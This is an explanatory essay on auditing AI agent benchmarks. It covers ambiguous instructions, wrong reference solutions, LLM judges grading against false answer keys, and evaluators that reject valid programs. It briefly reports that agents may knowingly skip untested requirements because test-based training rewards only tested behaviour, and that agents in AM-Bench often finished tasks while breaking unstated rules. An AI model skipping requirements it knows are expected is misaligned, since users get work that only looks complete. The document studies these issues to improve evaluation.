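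A precaution that most developers would endorse but many would forget is harder to judge. Suppose only two of the five remember to keep the program from overwriting files elsewhere. Counting the passing solutions would suggest a defect, but all five would probably agree that the program should not overwrite those files. The other three failed through a lapse of skill or insight, which ABA does not count against a task. By contrast, developers who kept the silent genes in the gene-length task could defend their choice even after hearing the alternative.

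An auditor can give competent people the instruction and both options, without revealing which one the author chose, and see whether they agree. If they do, the unstated choice tests judgement, but if they split, passing depends on a guess. Knowing the author's choice would make either option look obvious in hindsight.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, used AI models as the readers. They examined programs that had already passed a benchmark's tests, wrote further tests for behaviour that the instruction seemed to require, and kept only those that the reference solution passed. When a program failed a new test, they had to decide whether the agent had missed a requirement or the instruction had left it unclear.

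The auditors blame the program when they can quote the requirement from the instruction. If the requirement is unstated, they calculate *ρ*, the share of models that skip it. A model skips a requirement if most of its passing programs fail the new test. If two of six models skip it, *ρ* is 0.33, and the auditors conclude that a reader could infer the requirement. If four of six skip it, *ρ* is 0.67. They treat any requirement with a *ρ* above 0.5 as ambiguous and blame the instruction.

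By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of original programming tasks, contain at least one ambiguous requirement. The official tests don't check these requirements, so they don't affect current scores. They would become hidden assumptions if the author added the new tests without changing the instruction.

In one of the 29 tasks, the agent must add a flag that shows whether a scrolling log is following the newest entries, but the instruction doesn't define the flag for when automatic scrolling is off. In that case, the reference solution sets it to false. All 30 programs that Yao and colleagues checked set it to true, because an empty log is already at its end. In another task, a monitoring tool reports that a website has recovered after two successful checks. The reference solution resets its success counter before making the report and gives a count of 0, while all seven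 programs give 2. Both answers are coherent in each task, and one sentence added to the instruction would specify which is required.

But models are imperfect substitutes for developers. Yao and colleagues point out that agents may recognize an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because training with tests gives no credit for untested behaviour. Different models can also misread a task in the same way, so 30 matching programs are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. The rule is least suitable for gaps that an author leaves deliberately. If four of six models failed to protect the archive program, *ρ* would mark the requirement as ambiguous, even though the author meant to expose that failure.

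Failure rates have the same limitation. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents' behaviour when different kinds of information are missing. When the goal was unclear, agents mostly stopped before completing the task and broke no rules. When a constraint was left unstated, they often carried on. In a task to create a storage bucket, 49 of 60 runs finished the job but broke the unstated rule, and no run succeeded. The count alone doesn't show whether the agents lacked caution or nobody could have known the rule.

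Benchmarks designed around missing information can reduce the uncertainty. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varies how clear the instruction is while keeping the environment and the correct safe action the same. It also records requests for clarification separately from wrong actions, which distinguishes agents that notice the missing information from those that guess badly.

Pu and colleagues also let agents ask a simulated user questions. On MCP-Atlas, this raised Opus 4.5's success on incomplete tasks from 47% to 78%. Models varied widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs, while Gemini 3 Flash asked none on SWE-bench Pro. The simulated user gave information only about the deleted details and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgement, so an agent had to work out what was missing before it could benefit.

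## What if the reference solution is wrong?

The reference program for the gene-length task makes a choice that the instruction doesn't mention but that a biologist could defend. Stating the choice in the instruction would fix this. Other reference solutions contain plain mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a false fact. These solutions need to be corrected, along with the expected answer if the evaluator relies on the solution's output. To tell the two problems apart, an auditor can ask whether any reasonable reading of the instruction would make the solution correct.

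### Blaming the instruction first

When a defect could lie in either the instruction or the reference solution, as is often the case, BenchGuard requires the auditing model to assign it to the instruction. The model may assign a defect to the solution only if something is objectively wrong, such as an off-by-one error. Tu and colleagues reason that task authors usually adapt their reference solutions from existing code, which tends to be complete, whereas assumptions go unrecorded in the instruction.

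The rule could also hide a faulty solution. Suppose an instruction is to find which of 10,000 genes differ significantly between patients and controls, and the reference program tests each gene at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Even if no gene differed, about 500 would appear significant by chance. The instruction doesn't mention a correction, so an auditor who follows the rule may report a missing detail and propose adding "do not correct the p-values". The artifacts would then be consistent, but every agent would have to repeat the author's mistake.

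The BIXBench question bix-31-q2 had both a vague instruction and a wrong expected answer. The instruction omitted how to handle batches, which are groups of samples that a laboratory processed separately and that may differ for technical reasons. The experts who revised the question also found the expected answer wrong, partly because the analysis behind it didn't adjust for batch. An auditor who reported only the vague instruction could have left the wrong answer in place.

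BenchGuard's split test gives some protection against a wrong reference solution, since someone could specify the batch method and still leave the old answer in the key. An auditor can also write out the unstated choice as a sentence and ask an expert whether it is sound practice. The expert would probably accept "drop genes with no expression" but would reject "do not correct the p-values".

The five auditing models applied the rule very differently. On the 50 BIXBench tasks, Gemini 3.0 Flash attributed 22 findings to errors in the reference solution and GPT-5.4 attributed 21, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 attributed only three each. Together, the five models attributed 220 findings to the instruction and 56 to the solution. These counts don't show how common faulty solutions are, because the rule favours attributing doubtful cases to the instruction.

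### Mistakes under any reading

Four of the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench are in the reference solution. The one in task 9 is a confusion between the Pearson correlation *r* and *R*², the coefficient of determination. When used to judge predictions, *r* measures how well they rise and fall with the true values, and *R*² measures how close they come to those values.

Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 3, 4 and 5. The predictions rise exactly in step with the truth, so *r* is a perfect 1. *R*² compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values around their mean:

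*R*² = 1 − (4 + 4 + 4) / (1 + 0 + 1) = −5

A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the mean. A program that computes one measure when the task requires the other is wrong, and adding detail to the instruction would not make it correct.

All five models identified a wrong deforestation rate in task 21. Only Opus 4.6 identified the contaminated test data in task 78, although all five could also read an agent's program. Contamination can be harder to find because the auditor may have to follow the data through the whole program, while a wrong rate may be visible in a single formula.

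The expected answer to bix-31-q2 had a further problem because the reference solution treated the gene FAM138A as protein-coding. The gene produces a long non-coding RNA, which cells don't translate into protein. Tu and colleagues call this a factual error, whereas they trace the other two reference-solution defects in the BIXBench set to vague instructions.

In each of these cases, the solution conflicts with something in the task or with a fact that an analyst could look up while doing the task. Comparing the artifacts does not help with one question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. The question shows an *Annunciation* by the painter Fra Angelico and asks whether the work was for a royal palace, a religious institution, a private home or a civic building. The answer key has "royal palace", but as Wang and colleagues point out, Fra Angelico painted this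 fresco for the Dominican convent of San Marco in Florence. A human reviewer agreed that the key was wrong.

The question is clear, the options include the right answer, and the evaluator correctly compares the chosen letter with the key. These artifacts are consistent with one another, but the key is wrong. MMMU-Pro also includes a version of the question with ten options and one with the text inside the image. All three versions share one key, so their agreement adds no evidence that the key is right.

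Finding such an error requires knowledge from outside the benchmark. ABA's model found this one, perhaps because the fresco is famous, but it might miss a similar mistake about an obscure dataset. More than a quarter of the issues that Wang and colleagues found in mathematics and science concerned grading, a category that includes wrong reference answers.

A correct solution can also stop working. In the Terminal-Bench task protein-assembly, the reference solution depends on sequences from the Protein Data Bank, an online archive. The archive now returns the letter X for certain parts of a protein, which broke a later step in the solution.

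### Running the solution through its own evaluator

The easiest check is to submit the reference solution to the task's evaluator as if an agent had written it. It requires no expert or language model. If the solution fails, either two of the artifacts conflict or something went wrong in the run.

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this for all 113 tasks in DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve had released a few days earlier. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's hand-written evaluators check what a program does, whatever its internal design. Kim ran ten tasks at a time on a rented machine, and the whole set took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

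In the first run, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim reasoned that such a uniform result must come from something the tasks shared, and found the fault in the audit's own set-up. The rented machine had the container software Docker but lacked Compose, a plugin that the grading framework needed. Every task had stopped before it reached the evaluator, so the failures were not evidence against the benchmark.

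After Kim installed the plugin, four solutions still failed:

- langchain-request-coalescing
- narwhals-rolling-window-suite
- prometheus-transactional-reload-status
- skrub-duration-encoding

Kim reran each of the four tasks on its own, in case they had been competing for the machine's resources, and they failed again. The cause could be a broken task, a test that passes only sometimes, or a change in outside software since Datacurve built the environment. Kim left the diagnosis to the maintainers and concluded only that nobody should trust the tasks until they finish it.

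In June, Datacurve released *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), which repaired outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests from some tasks. Those repairs match two of Kim's three explanations, but they don't show what went wrong in the four tasks. Overall pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version.

A reference solution can be broken without distorting scores. In the Terminal-Bench task make-doom-for-mips, the solution tried to install software from an outdated package list, and the maintainers repaired it without changing the instruction or the tests. Wang and colleagues left this repair out of their count of defects because the fault didn't affect agents. In ScienceAgentBench, the grading relies on the reference program's output, so a mistake in that program affects agents.

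If the reference solution passes, the environment can run it and the evaluator accepts at least one submission. A pass is much weaker evidence that the solution is correct, because the expected answer often comes from the solution itself, as in the gene-length task. Suppose the task is to report the *R*² of a straight line fitted by least squares, but the reference solution computes *r* and gets 0.80. *R*² is the square of *r* for such a line, so the correct answer is 0.64. If the task's author copies 0.80 into the evaluator, the reference solution passes and an agent that reports 0.64 fails.

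A reference solution's pass is more informative when the tests are hand-written, as in DeepSWE, but an author who misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both the solution and the tests. A pass also doesn't show that the evaluator accepts other valid solutions or rejects bad ones. An evaluator that accepts everything would also pass the reference solution, so it makes sense to check that an empty solution fails.

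Some benchmark authors ensure that the reference solution passes by discarding every test it fails. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild existing software. A commenter on the essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* found one task with 79 tests, about 10% of its total, discarded under the label "gold_fail". This is defensible in ProgramBench because the original program defines the behaviour that agents must reproduce. It is riskier when the reference solution is supposed to satisfy a separate instruction, because the discarded tests may expose its mistakes.

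An auditor who doubts a reference solution needs evidence that doesn't come from it. For a calculation, that could mean working a small case by hand or asking an expert to solve the task from the instruction alone.

### Model judges and wrong reference answers

Some benchmarks, including BIXBench, use a language model to compare an agent's answer with the reference answer. Such a judge could in principle detect that the reference is wrong and accept a correct answer anyway.

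*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 judge models grade answers against false references. The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. Each judge then graded two answers separately, one matching the original reference and one matching the false replacement. Judges were supposed to follow the reference they received, which meant accepting the false answer and rejecting the true one. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that did so.

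Some of the false references were random answers of the same type, such as one person's name in place of another's. Others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. The table gives percentage accuracy on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The two sets contain different questions, so each has its own result for correct references.

| Judge | Random set, correct reference | Random set, false reference | Plausible set, correct reference | Plausible set, false reference |
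|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 84.7 | 69.1 |

GPT-5 nearly always followed the false reference. The other three models often didn't, but that wouldn't necessarily help an agent with the right answer. Verdicts were scored against the false reference, so a judge that relied on its own knowledge would accept the right answer, reject the one that matched the reference, and score 0%. A judge that rejected both would score 50%, almost exactly GPT-4o's result with random references. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the answer matched the false reference, so GPT-4o probably rejected most answers, whether they were right or matched the reference.

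Llama-3.3-70B did sometimes accept a true answer that contradicted the reference. Even if it rejected every answer that matched a random false reference, its score of 36.2% means that it accepted at least 27.6% of the true answers. But an agent could hardly rely on that, and the judges followed plausible references more often than random ones. Real mistakes in answer keys are likely to be plausible, as "royal palace" is for a Renaissance painting.

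Changing the prompt affected GPT-4o's behaviour but didn't make it reliable. With random references on SciQ, its accuracy was 48.7 percentage points lower when the reference was false than when it was correct. A stricter instruction to follow the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points, while asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2.

Lee and colleagues regard overriding the reference as a failure, since the judge's job is to apply the reference it receives. *VerifyBench* (2025) also instructs the judge not to check the answer for itself. This makes grading predictable, but every mistake in the reference carries over to the scores. When a judge relies on its own knowledge, its own mistakes can affect the scores instead. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges first answered the question themselves and used their answer as the reference. They became better at spotting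 wrong answers when their own was right, but graded less accurately when it was wrong.

*Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a judge rejected a correct answer because of an error in a real benchmark's reference answer. The problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general formula that covers all the pairs. The judge, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the reference as correct.

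Another judge, Omni-Judge, accepted the formula, though for the wrong reasons. It was the much weaker judge overall. Ballon and colleagues had two mathematicians examine 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where neither the problem nor its reference was faulty.

The disagreements also exposed 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. A mathematician had already read every problem in the dataset twice, but had checked only the questions, not the answers. Comparing judges can therefore find suspect references with little effort, but it misses cases where both judges follow the same wrong reference.

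## What does an agent's own program add?

Where a task's instruction leaves a choice open, the reference solution shows only the option its author chose. An agent's program can show another option that a reader might choose. The agent wrote the program from the instruction and the task's files, without seeing the reference solution or the tests, so it had to make the same choices itself. An auditor can compare the two programs and check whether the instruction settles each difference.

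### Two readings of one instruction

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define ambiguity in a way that suits this comparison. A requirement is ambiguous if it has two plausible readings and there is at least one input *x* for which they call for different outputs:

*F*₁(*x*) ≠ *F*₂(*x*)

One of their examples is an instruction to remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. A program could keep only the numbers that occur once, or it could keep one copy of each number. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the first program would return 1, 3, 5 and the second would return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both would return the same result for a list without repeats, so a difference between two programs affects the score only if the task's data include a case where their outputs differ.

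*ClarifyGPT* (2023) turned the idea into an automatic check. A model writes several programs for one requirement, and software runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the method treats the requirement as ambiguous. This assumes that different outputs come from different readings of the requirement, but a bug in one program can also make the outputs differ.

Yang and colleagues rewrote clear programming tasks to make them ambiguous, then had each model write five programs for every version. They measured the conflict rate, which is the share of program pairs that get different results on at least one test. On HumanEval benchmark tasks, GPT-4's conflict rate was 14.1% with clear wording and 28.3% with ambiguous wording. When they compared programs by several models on a harder set of tasks, the rates were 51.0% and 57.3%.

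Suppose an auditor believes that one task in four is ambiguous, which means odds of 1 to 3. A conflict between two GPT-4 programs is about twice as likely if the task is ambiguous, so it raises the odds to 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. In the comparison across models, a conflict is only 1.12 times as likely, and the probability rises from 25% to 27%. Knowing only that two programs disagree is therefore weak evidence. The auditor has to look at what they disagree about. (GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models probably make fewer careless mistakes, which would make their disagreements more informative.)

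Asking a model directly whether a requirement is ambiguous worked poorly in the same experiments. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval requirements that contained an ambiguous word, but it also flagged most of the clear ones. When two programs differ, the auditor at least has a specific line of code to check against the instruction.

### What a pass or a failure can mean

The auditor can also see whether the agent's program passed. The table lists the main explanations that remain possible, depending on whether the program passed and whether it made the same choices as the reference solution.

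| | Agent's program passes | Agent's program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same choices as the reference solution | The instruction made the choices clear. The agent guessed them or followed a common habit. Both programs share a mistake. | The agent's program has a bug. The evaluator requires an unstated detail, such as a file format. The environment or time limit stopped the run. |
| Different choices | The difference doesn't affect the result. The evaluator accepts several valid answers. The evaluator accepts wrong answers. | The reference solution contains a hidden assumption. The agent missed a clear requirement. The reference solution is wrong. An unrelated bug caused the failure. |

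In the gene-length task, an agent that keeps the silent genes E and F gets −0.33 instead of 1.00 and fails. The auditor then checks the instruction, finds no mention of a filter, and can conclude that the agent didn't overlook a stated requirement. If the instruction had said "use only genes with non-zero expression", the same failure would count against the agent.

An agent that happens to drop genes E and F gets 1.00 and passes. Its program agrees with the reference solution, but the instruction still omits the filter, so agreement with one agent doesn't show that the task is sound. Another agent might drop the same genes and fail because it writes "r = 1.00" where the evaluator expects a bare number.

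A program can also pass after making a different choice. One agent might drop every gene with a mean expression below 1, which is harmless because it removes the same two genes. Another might drop E and F and then calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values instead of the values themselves. Length and expression rise together in the remaining four genes, so the Spearman correlation is also 1.00 and the agent passes, even though the instruction asks for the Pearson correlation.

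Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 show that both real passes and real failures can be misleading. In the task polyglot-c-py, the agent writes one file that works in both C and Python. The original test rejected the work if the folder contained anything else, which the instruction didn't forbid. Buchanan and colleagues report that 5% of attempts passed before the repair and 80% afterwards. In overfull-hbox, a faulty build had left the evaluator without the correct answers, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the maintainers fixed the task.

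Many failures provide no evidence of how the agent interpreted the task. In the repaired benchmark, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. An auditor should check that the agent finished before concluding that it skipped a step on purpose.

### How BenchGuard uses the program

BenchGuard's trace-informed audit keeps the prompt and six phases of its static audit and adds the agent's code at the end. It can also include the evaluator's verdict and log. BenchGuard instructs the auditing model to use the program as evidence of how one agent interpreted the task, and to look especially for hidden assumptions, ambiguity and evaluator anchoring (rejecting valid solutions because they differ from the reference solution).

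The prompt also includes instructions not to assume that the agent is right and to keep the benchmark's own artifacts as the main source. A reminder in the opening phase describes the program as "one plausible interpretation of the task, not as ground truth". The model works out what the instruction requires in that phase, so if it adopted the agent's reading there, it would carry that reading into every later comparison.

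Tu and colleagues expect agents' programs to help most with problems that are hard to spot by reading code without running it. For instance, an evaluator's comparison may look reasonable but reject a correct output because its rows are in a different order.

### ScienceAgentBench with full programs

Tu and colleagues repeated their audit of ScienceAgentBench with the agents' complete programs. The table shows how many of the 12 confirmed defects each model matched.

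| Auditor | Exact, static | Exact, with programs | Exact or partial, static | Exact or partial, with programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Any of the five | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Four of the five models found more root causes with the agents' programs, and the fifth found the same number. Their exact matches rose from 38 to 46 out of 60. The five audits of all 102 tasks cost $27.57 with the programs and $22.72 without them.

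The models also reported more findings with programs, 194 on the 12 defective tasks compared with 145 without. The published percentages imply that 117 of the 194 matched a known defect at least partly, compared with 73 of the 145. Almost all the extra findings therefore pointed to a real defect, although many repeated one another. These counts leave out the other 90 tasks, so they don't show whether the programs also led to more false alarms on tasks without a confirmed defect.

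The gains are encouraging but small in absolute terms. Opus 4.6 improved by one defect. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 improved by three each, and if three results changed by chance, all three would change in the same direction one time in four. The pattern across models is more persuasive than any one model's gain, but all five models read the same tasks, so their gains aren't independent.

The list of defects came from BenchGuard's own auditing, so it may also favour the audits with programs. The five models together match every item on the list when they can read programs, as one would expect if such audits had found some of the defects originally. It is also unclear which defects the programs helped to expose, because Tu and colleagues report results by defect only for the audits with programs and give only totals for the static ones.

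### BIXBench with short summaries

On BIXBench, the auditing models received short summaries of an agent's actions instead of its full program. The table gives their matches with the 24 issues that experts had fixed.

| Auditor | Exact, static | Exact, with summaries | Exact or partial, static | Exact or partial, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 16 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
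| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 19 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 21 | 23 | 23 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash gained five exact matches and Opus 4.6 lost five. The total across all five models rose only from 53 to 54 out of 120.

Most of these changes were between exact and partial matches. Flash had 23 exact or partial matches both with and without summaries, but it identified more root causes with them. Opus 4.6 identified five fewer root causes with summaries, but its total of exact and partial matches fell by only one. The summaries seem to have affected how precisely the models described a problem more than whether they noticed it.

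Some of the changes in the table could come from the judging. Gemini 3.0 Flash judged the matches, and its verdicts agreed with Sonnet 4.6's on only 79% of 247 pairs of findings and issues from the static audits. Chance could also have affected the audits, because Tu and colleagues ran each Gemini model only once, at a setting that lets its answers vary between runs. A second run might shrink or enlarge Flash's gain.

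Tu and colleagues suggest that summaries helped less because they contain less information than programs. This is plausible. In the gene-length task, a summary such as "calculated the correlation for protein-coding genes" would fit both a program that dropped E and F and one that kept them, while a line of code would show which the agent had done.

But the two experiments differ in other ways. Nearly all the BIXBench issues are in the instruction, while five of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects are in the reference solution or the evaluator. The two lists of problems also have different origins. A direct test would use the same tasks and auditing model, and vary only whether the model received a program or a summary.

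Bix-32-q2 was the only issue that the five models matched exactly with summaries but not without them. In it, "KEGG enrichment" can mean either of two standard methods. Tu and colleagues say this ambiguity was easier to identify when the summary showed the analysis an agent had run.

This case suggests that an agent's program can be most useful when a phrase is ambiguous, because the reference program then has no extra step that would reveal the problem. If the agent used the other method, the auditor can see it in the agent's program without having to think of it.

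An agent's program helps only if the agent reads an ambiguous phrase differently from the author, or at least if the summary describes the agent's reading in enough detail. Even with summaries, all five models missed the ambiguous phrase "frequency ratio" in bix-54-q7.

### Auto Benchmark Audit with traces

Auto Benchmark Audit uses agents instead of a single prompt like BenchGuard's. A collector agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's files are. An auditor agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in most of the audits, then opens the files and investigates over several steps. Every finding has a category, a severity, the paths of the supporting files, an explanation of the harm and a suggested fix.

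Wang and colleagues ran the static version on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. On the six benchmarks where they measured cost, the static version came to roughly $0.60 per task.

In the trace-informed version, the auditor also reads the test results, the agent's final output and the full log of its reasoning and actions. The log can show why the agent made a choice. If an agent notes that the instruction doesn't specify whether to drop silent genes and then decides to keep them, that is better evidence of a gap in the instruction than code that keeps them without comment.

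Under the prompt, the auditor should not blame the agent for every incomplete solution. If a program lacks something, the auditor must check whether the requirement appears in the instruction or only in the tests. An unfair test still counts as a finding even if the agent would have failed anyway because of other mistakes.

Wang and colleagues compared the two versions on eight benchmarks. With traces, the auditor flagged 8.5% more tasks as having major issues and 2.4% fewer as having only minor ones, or 6.1% more overall. These appear to be percentages of all tasks rather than relative changes, since 8.5 − 2.4 = 6.1.

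On average, the static audit also gave a major rating to 53% of the major issues that the trace-informed audit found, ranging from 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Wang and colleagues excluded the mathematics benchmark AIME because it has so few tasks. This agreement rate ignores issues that only the static audit rated as major. Suppose the trace-informed audit flags 20 tasks, the static audit flags 12, and 10 tasks are on both lists. Agreement is 10/20, or 50%. It would still be 50% if the static audit had flagged the same 10 tasks plus 30 that the trace-informed audit did not flag.

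Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to differences in the evidence the audits used. Auditors found contamination during a run and changes in the environment only from traces, because finding these problems requires seeing what happened when the task ran. Ambiguous metadata and tests that leak the answer showed up mainly in the static audits. An auditor with a trace has the same task files and could in principle find these problems too, so the trace may distract the auditor from them.

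Wang and colleagues take the overlap as support for the static audit, which found about half of these major issues without any runs. But the static audit did not rate the other half as major. Some of that gap may be unrelated to traces, since two static audits of the same task can also disagree. Repeating the static audit would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

A trace might also bias the auditor, who may search harder for a fault in the task after seeing that the agent failed. To check this, Wang and colleagues sorted the flagged tasks by whether the agent had passed. On most of the benchmarks, the trace-informed audit flagged about as many passed tasks as the static audit did, or more. The extra findings therefore don't come only from failures. Knowing about a failure could still make a finding more likely, so a stricter test would remove the result from the trace before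 the auditor reads it.

### Checking the findings against maintainers' repairs

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed repairs to 22 tasks without seeing ABA's findings, so their repairs can be used to check ABA without relying on Wang and colleagues' own judgement of what counts as a defect. Wang and colleagues set aside four tasks whose repairs concerned only resources or the reference solution, and divided the rest into 21 issues. ABA's trace-informed audit identified the root cause of 14 issues (66.7%) and came close on another three.

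The audit missed the hidden requirement in query-optimize that the database file stay unchanged. About half of all attempts at that task passed before the repair. If the auditor's trace came from an agent that left the database alone, the run would not have revealed the requirement. An agent that changed the file would have failed, and that failure would have exposed the requirement.

The maintainers' list is independent of ABA, but not of traces. Buchanan and colleagues' audit, which helped produce the repairs, drew on earlier runs as well as task files and users' reports. The list may therefore overrepresent problems that are visible in traces.

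The figure of 14 also doesn't show how many issues ABA would have found without traces, because Wang and colleagues don't give a static result for the same list. The closest comparison is an indirect one between ABA's static audit, which found major issues in five of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and its trace-informed audit, which found them in seven tasks that the maintainers' repairs didn't cover. The two audits may have used different versions of Claude Opus, so traces may not account for the whole difference.

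Reviewers examined all 11 findings on those seven tasks. They agreed fully with eight, partly with one, and rejected two. One confirmed finding was that the instruction for pytorch-model-cli doesn't specify how to prepare an image before a model classifies it. Treating everything outside the maintainers' list as a false alarm would therefore have understated ABA's precision, the share of its findings that are correct.

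When OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it named two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. ABA had rated both as major without searching the web. When ABA and BenchGuard's static audit both used Opus 4.6, ABA matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13. Each matched 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects.

### Why 92% and 73% are not comparable

Reviewers agreed fully with 23 of 25 major findings (92%) from ABA's trace-informed audit and with 73% of the 56 from its static audit. The two samples come from different benchmarks, so the higher agreement may not mean that traces make findings more reliable. All 25 trace-informed findings concern SWE-bench Verified, while the 56 static findings come from 12 benchmarks that also cover mathematics, images, office work and web browsing.

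The difference could arise even if traces had no effect on precision. Suppose the static audit were also right 92% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but only 71% of the time on the other benchmarks. If five of the 56 static findings came from SWE-bench Verified, the expected precision for the whole sample would be:

(5 × 0.92 + 51 × 0.71) / 56 = 0.73

The two audits would then be equally reliable on the one benchmark they share, and the published figures would be the same. Findings about SWE-bench Verified might be easier to get right because its tasks all have the same form, whereas a finding about a painting or a spreadsheet may depend on specialist knowledge.

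The samples are also small. With 23 successes out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 99%, and with 41 out of 56, from about 60% to 84%. To measure what traces contribute, researchers would need to run both audits on the same tasks and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which audit produced them.

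## How do you show that an evaluator accepts only one implementation?

An evaluator should accept every program that does what the instruction asks and reject every program that doesn't. An author who writes the tests with one solution in mind can easily produce an evaluator that accepts little else. This problem is called evaluator anchoring, and the clearest proof of it is a valid program that the evaluator rejects. Agents' failed attempts are a good place to look for such a program.

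### Two sets of programs

Let *S* be the set of programs that satisfy the instruction and *A* the set that the evaluator accepts. Ideally the two sets are identical. A program in *S* but outside *A* shows that the evaluator is too strict, and a program in *A* but outside *S* shows that it is too loose.

The instruction in the gene-length task is to compute the Pearson correlation, with no mention of a filter, but the evaluator accepts only answers close to 1.00.

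| Program | Result | In *S*? | In *A*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, silent genes dropped (the reference solution) | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Pearson, all genes | −0.33 | Yes | No |
| Spearman, silent genes dropped | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| Spearman, all genes | −0.41 | No | No |

The evaluator is too strict, since it rejects the Pearson program that uses all the genes, and too loose, since it accepts the Spearman program. The reference solution doesn't show either problem, because it is normally both correct and accepted.

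An evaluator can reject valid work without being anchored to one implementation. In the Terminal-Bench 2 task train-fasttext, the evaluator used a software package that could fail to load models that the same library had produced. This fault caused it to reject valid work regardless of the agent's method.

An auditor can easily check whether a program belongs to *A* by running it, but deciding whether it belongs to *S* takes judgement, because a vague instruction leaves room for many defensible programs. An author can repair a mismatch by adding a sentence to the instruction, which shrinks *S*, or by relaxing the test, which enlarges *A*.

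### Testing a rejected program

A failed attempt is already known to lie outside *A*, so the auditor has to find out whether it belongs to *S*, or would without its unrelated bugs:

1. Choose a program that failed although the agent finished its work.
2. Find the failing check in the evaluator's log.
3. Look for the requirement behind that check in the instruction, the supplied files and the standard knowledge of the field. If it is there, the agent made a mistake and this check is fair.
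4. If it isn't there, repair any unrelated bugs in the program, leave the disputed choice alone and run the evaluator again.
5. Change only the disputed choice to match the reference solution, and run the evaluator once more.

If the repaired program fails only the disputed check and then passes after the last change, that one choice made the difference.

The repairs are needed because a program with a real bug is outside *S*, and the evaluator is right to reject it even if one of its checks is unfair. The repaired program shows that the check can make a valid solution fail. The auditor can rewrite part of the agent's program, or even write an alternative from scratch, because the conclusion is about the evaluator. Starting from the agent's program mainly saves the auditor from having to think of an alternative.

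One correct program that the evaluator rejects is enough to show that the evaluator is too strict, but not how often agents fail for this reason, which depends on how many make the same implementation choice.

### The Windows 3.11 task

In install-windows-3.11, the Terminal-Bench task with the unstated socket path, *S* is large and *A* is much smaller. The instruction calls for "appropriate interfaces to allow external keyboard control". The emulator, QEMU, has a control channel called a monitor, through which other programs can send keystrokes. The monitor can use a plain-text protocol (HMP) or a structured one (QMP), and programs can reach it through a network port, a socket file or other routes.

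Wang and colleagues report that the instruction specifies no protocol, connection type or path. But the test sends HMP commands such as "sendkey f1" to the socket file /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, where the reference solution opens its monitor.

Suppose an agent puts an HMP monitor on network port 4444 and also misspells the name of the disk image, so Windows never starts and the keyboard test fails. The instruction doesn't rule out a network port, but the misspelling is a real bug. The auditor corrects the name and runs the evaluator again. Windows now starts and accepts keystrokes through port 4444, but the test still fails because it finds no socket file. When the auditor moves the monitor to the expected path, the test passes. The program with the corrected name and the network port is therefore in *S* but outside *A*.

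Wang and colleagues suggest two fixes. The task's author could state in the instruction that the HMP monitor must be available as a UNIX socket at that path. Stating only the path would not be enough, since an agent could put a QMP monitor there and the test's plain-text commands would fail. Alternatively, the test could read QEMU's command line and use whichever monitor the agent set up. This would let the agent choose the monitor but require a more complicated test, which could have faults.

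The evidence for this defect is strong. A human reviewer agreed with the finding, and the benchmark's maintainers had independently addressed the same problem in their repairs.

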